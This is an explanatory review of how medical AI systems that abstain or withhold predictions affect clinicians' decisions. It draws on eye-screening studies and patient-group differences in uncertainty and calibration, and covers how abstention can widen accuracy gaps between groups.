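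Clinicians also rated cases as harder when the AI withheld its prediction. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average difficulty rating was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with the bad predictions and 1.27 with those predictions withheld. This increase is small and probably doesn't explain the missed treatments. It was about the same for clinicians who had used decision-support tools (0.12 points) as for those who had not (0.11), yet only the second group missed many more treatments.

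Of these explanations, the one that fits the results best is that clinicians misread a withheld prediction as evidence against the disease. It would also be the easiest to fix. The message could state that the disease remains possible and that the clinician should check for it. Jabbour and colleagues think formal training might also help, but neither idea has been tested yet.

### A wildlife experiment where the message helped

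In an earlier experiment, people made better decisions when told that a model had deferred. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people recruited online to look for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Each person judged 80 photographs on which the model had deferred. A quarter came with no message, a quarter with a note that the model had deferred, a quarter with the model's prediction, and a quarter with both the note and the prediction.

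People were right about 58.4% of the photographs with no message and 61.9% of those with only the note. Bondi and colleagues think the note led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. Seeing the prediction lowered accuracy on average. When it appeared without the note, a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points and a correct one raised it by 5.1, so showing it would have helped overall only if the model was right more than 63% of the time. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that it was right on exactly half. Among all the photographs on which the model deferred in testing, it was right on 58%, which is still below that threshold.

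The message most likely helped there, and not in the hospital cases, because each photograph involved a single question. When the model deferred, no other scores appeared next to the gap, so there was less reason to read anything into it. Jabbour and colleagues make a similar point about their own design, in which clinicians had to reason from an incomplete set of predictions. The hospital experiment is the better guide to the many hospital systems that report on several conditions at once. A model that predicts one condition, such as sepsis, is closer to the photograph cases.

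The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. Half of the photographs contained an animal, so if the note had made people more reluctant to report one, they would have missed more animals but reported fewer false sightings, and the two effects would have roughly cancelled out in the accuracy figures. Bondi and colleagues warn that their result is unlikely to hold across other datasets, uses and levels of expertise.

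### What happens to the predictions that remain

Abstentions could also change how clinicians treat the predictions they do see. In the financial experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, self-described experts accepted 53% of the AI's later advice when it had sometimes abstained, compared with 38% when it had always advised. The other participants accepted 68% and 73%, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

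When the AI's prediction was accurate, clinicians' treatment accuracy rose from 76% to 81% in the group that saw every prediction and to 83% in the group whose system withheld the bad ones. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 80% to 86% in both groups. This suggests that occasional abstentions don't put clinicians off the rest of the advice, but there is little evidence that they make clinicians noticeably more receptive to it.

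More recent work has looked at ways to make physicians check the advice while still showing it to them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a behavioural nudge reduces automation bias among 72 physicians with AI training, who assessed six cases alongside a language model.

### The best case for withholding

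The abstaining system in the 2025 experiment was better than any real one could be, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide which predictions to withhold. They did this on purpose, to separate clinicians' reactions from the quality of the selection. But yes-or-no predictions that are wrong nine times in ten would be right nine times in ten if reversed, so a hospital that could identify them in advance should reverse them and show them. In a real system with accurate probabilities, at least half of the withheld predictions are right.

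The experiment therefore tests withholding under the most favourable conditions, where there is almost no good advice to lose. Even so, clinicians did no better than they had without the AI, and somewhat worse on treatment. The experiment cannot show how much clinicians lose when the withheld prediction would have been right. The closest evidence is that accurate predictions raised treatment accuracy by about five points, but those predictions were for other diagnoses, on which clinicians did better to begin with.

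If correct advice added the same five points on the withheld diagnoses, showing a prediction would be better than giving clinicians no AI when the model is right more than about 71% of the time. It would be better than telling clinicians that the AI has abstained when the model is right more than about 29% of the time. The underlying rates are too uncertain to rely on either number, but a hospital that uses the accuracy of clinicians without AI to decide what to withhold could withhold far too much.

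There is further reason for caution about the missed treatments, because the comparison with clinicians working alone is weaker than the randomized comparison between showing and withholding the bad predictions. Everyone did the cases without AI first, and no group did all nine cases without AI, so some of the change might come from tiredness or from getting used to the survey. The clinicians were also reading short case descriptions for a \$50 gift card, and about nine in ten worked at university hospitals. With a real patient, they might look harder for a disease on which the AI had abstained, or be too busy to do so.

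Jabbour and colleagues report no results by patient group, and they had bad predictions for only 23 patients, too few to split by group. But if the effect is real and similar for everyone, groups whose predictions are withheld more often would miss more treatments. Suppose a system abstains on 10% of the patients who need treatment in one group and 20% in another. An extra 11 missed treatments per 100 abstentions would then leave about one more patient untreated per 100 who need treatment in the first group, and about two more in the second.

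## Which patients get no result from eye-screening AI, and what happens to them?

Eye screening is a good place to study which groups have AI predictions withheld more often, because the systems used there already abstain on many real patients. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness, but early treatment can prevent sight loss. Vision is often normal in the early stages, so clinics regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, and some clinics use software to read the photographs.

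If a photograph is too poor to read, the software reports that it is ungradable and gives no diagnosis. The patient then usually goes to an eye specialist, who can examine the eye directly. This is close to the textbook case in which every abstention leads to a better test, so mistakes by unaided clinicians matter less here than in hospital diagnosis. Patients still lose time and pay for travel, and those who never reach the specialist go unscreened.

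### From photograph to referral

*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) describes the full sequence for a system tested at eight US primary care sites. A staff member photographs each eye with a handheld camera, and software checks the focus, exposure, colour balance and area of retina covered. If the photograph fails, the staff member can make up to three attempts. If they all fail, the patient gets drops to widen the pupils and waits up to half an hour before up to three more attempts. If those fail too, the system reports "insufficient quality" and refers the patient to an eye care provider. If a photograph passes, a separate part of the system reports whether it found disease.

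The quality check works like the confidence threshold in selective prediction, except that it scores the photograph rather than the diagnosis. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a Google system that has screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. The system's developers set the quality threshold to favour accurate diagnosis, and the researchers note that each institution could in principle choose its own.

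The threshold for rejecting poor images can greatly change reported accuracy. In *Retinograd-AI*, Naik, Al-Khuzaei and colleagues (2025) built a quality check for images of inherited retinal diseases and paired it with a model that predicts which gene is responsible. The right gene was among the model's top five predictions for 69% of the gradable images and 34% of the ungradable ones. The researchers warn that aggressive filtering can make a model appear much more accurate than it would be in routine care.

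### Why the rate varies so much

*Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Tran, Estevez and colleagues, 2025), a review of 18 studies, reports that AI systems could not grade 3% to 24% of images. The rate was higher in a German study included in the review, where a program called EyeArt rejected 36% of images in a general practice, while an ophthalmologist rejected 16%. Using the AI would have increased referrals by 72%.

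Yet the same version of EyeArt graded 99.8% of the 1,996 images in *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*, so the software can't be the main reason for such a large difference from the German practice. Staff in that study used one model of camera under identical lighting, while dirty lenses and stray light spoiled some of the German practice's photographs.

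Some causes are in the eye. Of the studies Tran and colleagues reviewed, six mention cataracts or other clouding, and two mention small pupils. Drops help with small pupils. In a US study from the same review, inexperienced staff at primary care sites got usable images from 90% of patients at the first attempt and from 97% when they could use drops. It is harder to get a usable image through a dense cataract. Still, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, which tested an earlier version of the system studied by Abràmoff and colleagues, reports that extra attempts and drops produced good enough images for 96% of participants.

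Whether a patient gets a result also depends on the clinic. *Implementation and sustainment of a statewide telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening network* covers 13,923 examinations at US clinics for underserved patients. The share of usable examinations in a year ranged from 66% to 93% between clinics. If poorer patients go to clinics with worse cameras or less practised staff, they will get fewer results even if their eyes are no harder to photograph.

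The software can also reject patients whose photographs are fine, and these abstentions should be the easiest to eliminate. According to *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, EyeArt cannot analyse one eye alone, so it reports both eyes as ungradable if either one is. The Oslo researchers got round this by uploading the good eye's images twice. Another system, IDx-DR, needs two images of each eye, which is a problem for patients with only one eye. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, missing images kept IDx-DR from analysing 7.8% of patients, compared with 5.7% for a rival that accepts a single eye.

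A strict quality threshold probably accounts for many more. In a random sample of 4,537 patients from the Indian programme, with one photograph each, the AI could not grade 947 (20.9%) and ophthalmologists could not grade 596 (13.1%). So the ophthalmologists could grade at least 351 (37%) of the photographs that the AI rejected. In the German study, the same calculation gives at least 56%. No rate is exactly right, because people also disagree about what is readable. The human readers in *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* called between 3% and 27% of images ungradable.

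Excluding patients can also make the share without a result look lower than it was in the clinic. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026) tested a camera that needs no pupil-dilating drops on 1,589 people in Liberia, and 27% of the images were ungradable. The researchers then excluded 232 people whose eye conditions had prevented good images. Of those who remained, 11.7% had no gradable eye. Counting the excluded people as having no result raises the share to about 25%.

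### What it costs to get no result

The best account of what happens to these patients is *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020). Google researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that were trying out the company's AI. The nurses normally sent photographs to a specialist and could wait up to ten weeks for a result, which the AI was supposed to give in ten minutes.

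Google's eye-screening AI rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. They had to tell patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which is hard for someone who can't easily take time off work or has no car. This frustrated the nurses, especially when they saw no sign of disease in the photograph, and they sometimes wasted time trying to retake or edit it.

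The researchers then had eye specialists review the rejected images alongside the patient's records and refer only the patients who needed it, according to *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), written by the study's lead researcher. This seems clearly better than automatic referral wherever a specialist can view the images remotely. In India, it could have spared at least a third of the patients with rejected photographs from being referred for that reason alone.

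Without such a review, failed photographs can make up a large part of a specialist's workload. *A 15 month experience with a primary care-based telemedicine screening program* describes a US programme in which clinicians read the photographs. They could read only 67%, and 55% of all referrals were for patients with at least one eye they could not assess.

Many patients also don't see a specialist when a clinic refers them. In one US study reviewed by Tran and colleagues, 51 of 92 patients referred by an AI system (55%) saw a specialist within a year, compared with 19% in an earlier group screened without AI. If a system gives no result for 20% of patients and 45% of those never see a specialist, then 9% of everyone who came for screening has not been screened at all.

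The real figure could be worse, because a patient who hears only that the photograph was unclear has less reason to see a specialist. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports that young people were more likely to see a specialist if they learned at the screening visit that they had signs of disease.

### How many of these patients have the disease?

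The harm from a missed appointment depends on how many of these patients have retinopathy. In *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* (Looker, Nyangoma and colleagues, 2012), researchers followed 3,567 people with newly diagnosed diabetes whose first images were ungradable in a screening programme that used human graders. At the next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had it and 28.4% still had ungradable images.

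Among the 2,554 people with a readable image the second time, 14% had retinopathy, compared with 19% of those with readable images at first screening, even though the disease had had longer to develop. But the 14% excludes the 1,013 people whose images failed twice. If a third of them had retinopathy, the rate for the whole group would also be about 19%. If all of them did, it would be 38%. The Scottish programme examines such patients with a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye, so many of them had probably been examined even though most of the results were missing from the national database the researchers used.

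The trial by Abràmoff and colleagues gives a better answer, because expert photographers also imaged the participants with superior equipment. Its counts imply that 98 eyes got no result from the AI but did get a diagnosis from the experts. Of these, 30 (31%) had the disease, compared with 29% of the eyes in the main analysis. So in this trial, eyes with no AI result were about as likely as the others to have retinopathy. A clinic that treated "no result" as good news would miss disease in about three in ten such eyes.

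Counting those 30 diseased eyes as missed lowers the system's sensitivity from about 71% (220 of 311 eyes) to 64.5% (220 of 341), the trial's worst-case figure. The trial's headline figure of 79.6% is higher than both because it is adjusted for the severity of disease.

Patients with ungradable images may also need a specialist for eye problems other than retinopathy. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* reports that 50% of these patients have some significant eye disease. A cataract that spoils the photograph may itself need treatment, so the referral is useful even if the patient's retina is healthy.

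### Age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity

Age makes the most difference. The table below gives the share of patients without a usable result in the Indian programme, *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, and the trial by Abràmoff and colleagues. In the second study, people read the images of 53,998 American Indian and Alaska Native patients. The trial's figures are for participants whom the researchers could not fully analyse.

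| | Older patients | Younger patients | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India (AI) | 32.5% (over 60) | 14.9% (60 or under) | 22.2% | 19.5% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native patients (human readers) | 31.8% (70 or over) | 6.8% (under 50) | 15.0% | 12.7% |
| US trial (AI) | 16.0% (65 or over) | 6.4% (under 65) | 7.7% | 9.1% |

Older people have more cataracts, which probably explains much of this, but the pattern does not hold for every eye disease. Among patients with inherited retinal diseases, Naik and colleagues' tool rated 39% of images from children under 15 as gradable, compared with about 80% from patients over 30. The differences between men and women are small, and the one in the US trial could easily be due to chance.

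The evidence on deprivation and ethnicity is more limited. *UK Biobank retinal imaging grading* (Warwick, Curran and colleagues, 2022) describes retinal images from 68,514 volunteers in a large British health study, again graded by people. Participants with an ungradable image in at least one eye were older, lived in more deprived areas and were more often male and non-White. They also had more of the medical conditions the researchers looked at and were more likely to take insulin. These are simple comparisons, so they can't separate the effect of ethnicity from those of age, poverty and illness. But they suggest that people who get no result tend to need more health care.

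Using an automated check, Naik and colleagues found that on average 80.2% of a White patient's images were gradable, compared with 67.7% for Asian patients, 67.8% for patients of mixed ethnicity and 74.5% for Black patients. The gap between White and Asian patients is too large to be explained by chance, but the study included only 30 patients of mixed ethnicity and 89 Black patients, so the figures for those groups are much less certain.

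The gap between ethnic groups may have more to do with disease than with skin or eye colour. The gradable share ranged from 27% to 93% depending on which gene was responsible, and the comparison by ethnicity does not adjust for this. If severe early-onset forms are more common among the Asian patients, that would make their images harder to read, but these patients would still go without a result more often.

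Abràmoff and colleagues, by contrast, report no racial, ethnic or sex bias on any outcome, which would include the share of patients who get a result. But they give test results by group only for sensitivity and specificity, which leave out the patients with no result.

The trial's closest figure to a no-result rate by group comes from comparing the 567 participants who could be fully analysed with the 52 who could not. At most about half of the 52 got no result from the AI, since it gave a result for 95.8% of participants. Among Black participants, 12% could not be fully analysed, compared with 8% of other participants. Among Hispanic participants, the share was 5%, compared with 11% of other participants. With so few people, these differences could be due to chance, and the trial could also have missed a real difference of several percentage points. The only clear difference was in age,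 which was not one of the characteristics tested for bias.

Age differences between ethnic groups can also hide or create a difference in their no-result rates. The *Supplementary appendix* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and Chambers, 2025) to an English screening study shows that 26% of White patients were 75 or over, compared with 18% of Black and 11% of South Asian patients. If older patients get fewer results, White patients in the study could have the highest no-result rate overall even if South Asian patients had a higher rate than White patients of the same age. A fair comparison would have to be between people of similar age.

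### When "no result" counts as a positive test

That English study, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, is the largest recent comparison of such systems. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight commercial systems on photographs from about 200,000 screening appointments in north-east London, where most patients are Black or South Asian. For moderate to severe disease, sensitivity was largely consistent across age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation.

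In this study, an ungradable image or a technical failure counted as a positive test, because a human grader would then look at the photographs. This choice affects the measured sensitivity. If a system flags 80 of 100 people with retinopathy, clears 10 and gives no result for 10, its sensitivity is 89% if those last 10 are left out, 80% if they count as missed and 90% if they count as positive. The English method is reasonable for a programme in which someone reviews every failed image, but a system could then reach a high and equal sensitivity in every group partly by abstaining more often in some of them.

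The downside of doing that would appear among healthy patients. The systems gave a positive result to between 4% and 61% of patients with no visible retinopathy, and within a single system this rate differed between patient groups by 0.5 to 44 percentage points. These differences could come from false alarms, ungradable images or both. The systems had to report ungradable images and technical failures separately from disease, so it should be possible to publish a no-result rate for each group.

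For patients in England, the two have much the same effect, since a human grader reads the photographs in either case. A group with more abstentions would mainly lose the speed and convenience of an automatic result. In the Thai clinics, under the original rule, patients would have had to go to another clinic on another day after an abstention.

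## Are models less certain about some groups of patients?

Eye-screening software usually abstains because a photograph is poor. A model that works from health records or a readable scan abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold, and the same threshold can produce very different abstention rates in two groups of patients. The training data may include few patients like those in one group, that group's records may be incomplete, or more of its patients may have risks in the range where the model abstains. The model's confidence may also be inaccurate for that group, which can lead to too few abstentions as well as too many.

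The clinical evidence is limited. Some studies find that models are less certain about some groups of patients, and others don't. Hardly any studies report how many predictions would be withheld for each group.

### Few similar patients in the training data

When a model is trained on few patients, its risk estimate for the same person can vary widely depending on which patients were in the sample. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) simulated this by training 1,000 versions of a risk model, each on a different random sample of 100 people. For one person with a true risk of about 50%, the estimates ranged from 14% to 85%. With 5,000 people in each sample, the estimates stayed within about ten percentage points of the true risk.

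Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that risk estimates are less certain for under-represented patients, and that a single risk figure hides this. They trained a model on only 500 heart-attack patients to predict death within 30 days. The model gave one patient a risk of 24%, with a 95% uncertainty interval from about 8% to 58%. A system that withholds only risks between 25% and 75% would show this prediction as a confident "no". A system that considered the interval would probably withhold it. A shortage of training cases therefore leads to more abstentions only if the confidence score reflects the added uncertainty.

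A model's certainty about a patient depends on how many people in the training data resemble that patient in the characteristics the model uses. Predictions for a small ethnic group need not be uncertain if its members are similar to everyone else in those characteristics, and an unusual patient from a large group can have a very uncertain prediction.

The resulting differences between groups can be small. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) calculates how precise a planned model of breast cancer recurrence would be for premenopausal and postmenopausal women. Premenopausal women made up 26% of the patients used in the calculation. If researchers trained the model on 920 women, its estimates of five-year risk would be off by an average of 3.2 percentage points for premenopausal women and 2.7 points for postmenopausal women.

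The researchers also considered a 20% risk threshold for offering chemotherapy. The model's average chance of placing a woman on the wrong side of it was 5.9% for premenopausal women and 3.0% for postmenopausal women. They call these differences small and unlikely to be an important fairness concern. That seems reasonable for the errors in risk, but the misclassification rate is nearly twice as high for premenopausal women, perhaps because more of them have risks close to 20%. The calculation also assumes that the model is otherwise correct, so it covers only the uncertainty from a limited sample.

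This kind of error shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size. If the study recruited more women from both groups, it would need about 1,300 participants instead of 920 to bring the premenopausal women's average error down to 2.7 points. Recruiting only extra premenopausal women would be cheaper, but the developers would then have to adjust the model so that its average predicted risk matched the real population's.

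Riley and Collins found a similar difference between the sexes in a heart-attack model trained on 752 patients. When they retrained it on resampled data, predictions moved by an average of 2.7 points for women and 1.7 for men. They suggest this is because women had slightly higher predicted risks, and higher risks tend to be less stable than those near zero. Judging from the paper's averages, women were also a minority of the patients, which may have contributed to the difference.

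### Missing and unreliable records

A model should be less certain about a patient when it has less information. *Dirichlet process mixture models to impute missing predictor data* describes a treatment-selection model for type 2 diabetes that can make predictions from incomplete records. The model's uncertainty falls as more of a patient's data become available, especially when the data include HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar.

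Incomplete records are probably more common among poorer patients and those from minority ethnic groups. According to *Supporting long-term condition management*, these patients are less likely to get their care consistently in one place and more likely to rely on emergency departments. Any one hospital may therefore hold only part of their history.

However, many models fill a gap with a typical value and then treat it as a real measurement. Fanconi, de Hond and colleagues (2023) replaced missing vital signs with the average in *A Bayesian approach to predictive uncertainty in chemotherapy patients*. If nobody recorded a patient's dangerously low blood pressure, such a model would use an average reading instead and might confidently predict a low risk. Patchy records can therefore cause extra abstentions in a system like COMPOSER, which checks for missing data, and confident errors in a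 system that doesn't.

### Risks close to the cut-off

A model that is perfectly calibrated for two groups can still abstain more often on one of them, and more training data would not remove this difference. For example, a system that withholds risks between 25% and 75% will rarely abstain on a group in which almost everyone's risk is below 10%, but will abstain more often on a group with many patients at 30% or 40%.

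*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) gives an example from education, using a model that predicts how pupils will do on maths questions. The model abstained on 20% of cases overall, but on 15–18% for pupils in school years 5 to 8 and 22–29% for those in years 9 to 11, probably because older pupils get harder questions, whose outcomes are less predictable. Rates for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender were all between 19% and 22%.

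In medicine, this cause is often hard to distinguish from a shortage of training data. Fanconi and colleagues studied 8,439 cancer patients to predict who would need emergency or hospital care within 30 days of starting chemotherapy. Their model estimated a range of possible risks for each patient. They counted a prediction as too uncertain to classify if 16%, roughly the overall rate of such events, fell within one standard deviation of the patient's average risk. This left 28% of patients unclassified, and a stricter rule based on a 95% interval left 46%.

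Uncertainty differed significantly by race, cancer type and cancer stage, and Riley and colleagues note that it was higher for Black patients than for Asian, White or other patients. One obvious explanation is a shortage of training cases, since only 233 patients (2.8%) were Black. Another is that Black patients needed emergency or hospital care more often (51 of 233, or 22%, compared with 653 of 4,630 White patients, or 14%). The model's uncertainty was greatest for predicted risks near 50%, so a group with higher risks would tend to have more uncertain predictions even if the training data included plenty of its members. Fanconi and colleagues tested whether uncertainty differed between groups, and that test cannot separate the two explanations.

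A system also doesn't necessarily withhold more predictions when they are more uncertain. Under the one-standard-deviation rule, it would show a risk of 50% plus or minus 10 points, because the whole range is above 16%. It would withhold a risk of 14% plus or minus 3 points, because that range includes 16%, even though the estimate is much more precise. Black patients could therefore have had the most uncertain predictions and still have had fewer of them withheld than other patients.

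### Confidence that is wrong for one group

All of this assumes that the model's confidence is roughly accurate. Suppose it isn't, and a system shows every prediction with a stated confidence of at least 75%. In this invented example, groups A and B each have 100 patients.

| | Shown (90% confidence) | Right among shown | Withheld (60% confidence) | Right among withheld | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
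| Group A | 80 | 72 | 20 | 12 | 20% |
| Group B | 90 | 63 | 10 | 6 | 10% |

The confidence is accurate for group A, since 72 of 80 is 90% and 12 of 20 is 60%. In group B, predictions with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time. With accurate confidence, none of group B's predictions would reach 75%, and the system would withhold them all. Instead, it withholds predictions half as often for group B as for group A, and clinicians see 27 confident errors in group B and 8 in group A. Conversely, if the model had only 70% confidence in predictions that were right 90% of the time, the system would withhold a lot of good advice.

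*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) gives a similar example in which a minority group's cases wrongly get low uncertainty scores, so the model makes predictions when it should abstain. This could easily happen in a hospital. As *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) explains, a chest X-ray model may learn to detect fluid around the lung from the chest tube doctors commonly use to treat it. The model can then fail on patients who have the fluid but no tube.

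There are signs of the same problem in a mammography study. Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography*, trained a model to sort mammograms into four categories of breast density. They measured its agreement with radiologists on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They also ran each image through the model 100 times with random parts of the network switched off, and recorded how much the predictions varied. These are the results for the four largest groups:

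| | Share of data | Agreement with radiologists | Average confidence | Variation between runs (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80.7% | 0.647 | 71.3% | 3.5 |
| Black | 13.1% | 0.641 | 70.8% | 3.9 |
| Hispanic | 3.7% | 0.573 | 71.5% | 4.3 |
| Asian | 1.8% | 0.627 | 70.4% | 3.5 |

Lu and colleagues found no significant relationship between race and uncertainty, but the model agreed with radiologists least often on Hispanic patients, and its confidence was just as high for them as for White patients. A confidence threshold would probably withhold a similar share of predictions for both groups, even though the model did worse on Hispanic patients. The variation between runs was higher for Hispanic patients, so it was at least some indication of the problem. The pattern was stronger for the rarest scanners, which had the lowest agreement (0.551), the highest average confidence (73%)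 and the greatest variation (5.9).

This is only one study, of breast density rather than cancer, and the agreement score also depends on the mix of densities in each group. But the study suggests that a hospital could find more abstentions for Hispanic patients when it uses one uncertainty measure and no difference when it uses another.

A hospital could check for this problem by measuring calibration separately in each group. Riley and colleagues stress that uncertainty figures are unhelpful if the model is poorly calibrated, because even a narrow interval can surround the wrong risk. But small groups provide too little data for this check. In the chemotherapy study, the researchers set aside a fifth of the patients for testing. If that included a fifth of the Black patients, the test set had about 47 Black patients, of whom about 10 needed emergency or hospital care.

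### Prediction sets and skin type

Dermatology models have the same difficulty with prediction sets, which are lists of possible diagnoses that get longer when the model is less certain. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (Lu, Lemay and colleagues, 2021) tested them on about 16,600 photographs of 114 skin conditions and compared patients by Fitzpatrick skin type, a scale from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). The usual method applies one cut-off to everyone. The researchers also tried a separate cut-off for each skin type, so that the sets would contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time for every type, not just on average.

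With one common way of building the sets, separate cut-offs only slightly reduced the gaps between skin types in coverage (how often the set contains the true diagnosis), from 2.6 to 2.4 percentage points on the researchers' measure. On the same measure, the gaps in set length rose from 3.5 to 9.7 diagnoses. The measure adds up the differences between every pair of skin types and divides by the number of types, so the average gap between two types is less than half of each figure. Even so, the model had to give some patients much longer lists to be about equally reliable for everyone.

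Skin types 1 and 6 had the longer sets, so a system that withheld predictions with long sets would abstain more often on patients with the lightest and darkest skin. Only about 4% of the photographs showed type 6, so a shortage of training cases is a plausible reason for its longer sets. For the lightest skin, the researchers point to a higher rate of malignant lesions. That explanation is less convincing for type 1 in particular, because its rate was 15.4%, almost the same as the 15.5% for type 2, which had shorter sets.

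Gaps in coverage could in principle be much larger than those in the skin-type study. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which the sets contain the true diagnosis for 92% of White patients and 62% of Black patients. Overall coverage is still about 90%, because only 5% of the patients are Black. The researchers measured coverage by diagnosis, but not by skin colour. On a dataset of seven skin conditions, coverage met the target overall but was below it for melanoma and above it for common moles.

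A short list without melanoma would look reassuringly certain to a clinician. Mehrtens and colleagues also advise against showing only predictions with a single diagnosis in the set, because the 90% guarantee does not apply to those cases on their own. Separate cut-offs for each group and diagnosis would help, but they need enough patients in every combination, which is hard to get for a rare cancer in a small group.

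*Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti, 2025) applied prediction sets to a newer system built on Google's Derm Foundation model. Most sets contained one or two diagnoses for images from mostly White patients, but several for images from Asian patients. The comparison is not fair because the Asian collection had 12 possible diagnoses instead of 8 and fewer training images (8,864 instead of 13,392).

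The researchers also trained one classifier on both collections and tested it on the six diagnoses they share. It was right on 65% of the images from Asian patients and 72% of those from mostly White patients. This comparison is better, but it measures accuracy rather than uncertainty, and the two collections may differ in other ways.

### Abstention rates that nobody reports

Very few clinical studies outside eye screening seem to report abstention rates by race, sex or age. There appear to be none for models that read chest X-rays or predict death in hospital, and there may be none for sepsis or readmission models either.

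*Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records* (2019) uses 200 models that predict death to compare uncertainty between groups of intensive-care patients. Lu and colleagues cite it as finding higher uncertainty for some demographic groups. Higher uncertainty need not lead to more abstentions, as the chemotherapy study shows.

*Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) reports how well a model that can abstain separates patients who will deteriorate from those who won't. It scored 0.72 for patients aged 18 to 45 and 0.86 for those over 60, where 1 is perfect. These scores do not show how many patients in each age group would have gone without a prediction.

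*Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026), which includes a test on X-rays used to estimate children's bone age, acknowledges that its system may abstain at different rates across groups, "which we did not audit". To check this, a hospital only has to count the predictions shown and withheld for each group at the threshold it uses, as *Knowing When to Defer* does for school pupils.

### When a higher abstention rate is harmful

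If a system abstains more often for one group of patients, their clinicians see fewer of its predictions. This harms those patients only if the predictions would have led to better decisions.

The invented clinicians from earlier are right 70% of the time alone and do better with a prediction if the model is right more than 60% of the time. Suppose a system abstains on 200 of 2,000 patients in one group and 400 of 2,000 in another. If the model would have been right on 80% of the withheld cases, withholding causes about 10 extra errors in the first group and 20 in the second. If it would have been right on only 50%, withholding prevents about 5 errors in the first group and 10 in the second, so the group with more predictions withheld benefits more.

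Whether withholding uncertain predictions helps or harms a group also depends on how well clinicians treat that group without the model. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) discusses this for criminal sentencing, where a model may abstain more often for women and people from racialised communities. The effect on them depends on how good the judge's decisions are without the model. In medicine, patients whom clinicians already misdiagnose more often may have the most to gain from a prediction, even a mediocre one.

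The reason the rates differ therefore matters. When a system abstains because the training data included few similar patients, the withheld predictions may well be poor. Showing them might not help much, and the greater unfairness is that the developers did not collect enough data to serve these patients. But if a system withholds an accurate risk estimate of 40% only because it is in the middle of the range, the patient may lose useful information. Withholding poor predictions can still be harmful, since the clinicians tested by Jabbour and colleagues missed more treatments after an abstention than when they worked without AI.

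Equal abstention rates do not show that a system is fair either. In the example of miscalibrated confidence, group B had better access to predictions than group A, but 30% of the predictions shown to its clinicians were wrong, compared with 10% for group A.

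## Can abstention widen the accuracy gap between groups?

If a model is often confidently wrong about the group of patients it serves worst, abstention can lower accuracy for that group while raising it overall. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, by Erik Jones, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues at Stanford, first showed this systematically. Later medical studies found the same effect in some models and the opposite in others.

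### Accuracy by group as coverage falls

Jones and colleagues trained models on five datasets in which a shortcut usually gives the right answer. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, for example, most people with blond hair are women, so a model can use gender to guess hair colour. The other four datasets covered birds, online comments, pairs of sentences and chest X-rays.

In the X-ray task described earlier, a model can learn to detect fluid around the lung from the chest tube that drains it. The researchers divided the X-rays into four groups by whether they showed fluid and whether they showed a support device such as a tube. Patients with fluid but no device need the prediction most, because doctors may not yet have diagnosed or treated them.

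The researchers chose the training X-rays so that fluid and device were both present or both absent in 90% of them. Only 5,467 of the 112,100 images showed fluid without a device. This selection made the shortcut stronger than in the original data, so the experiment shows what can go wrong but not how often.

If *p* is the probability the model gives its favoured answer, its confidence is

½ ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

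This value is 0 when *p* is 50% and about 1.1 when *p* is 90%. It puts cases in the same order as *p*, so setting a threshold on it is equivalent to using the ordinary confidence threshold. The system doesn't use the patient's group.

As the threshold rose, accuracy over all shown cases rose on all five datasets. The worst group, meaning the one with the lowest accuracy before any abstention, often did not benefit:

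- On the celebrity photographs, where the worst group tends to be blond men, its accuracy fell.
- On the X-rays, birds and comments, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. It never gained more than ten percentage points until very few cases were left, according to the researchers' summary for the Stanford AI Lab.
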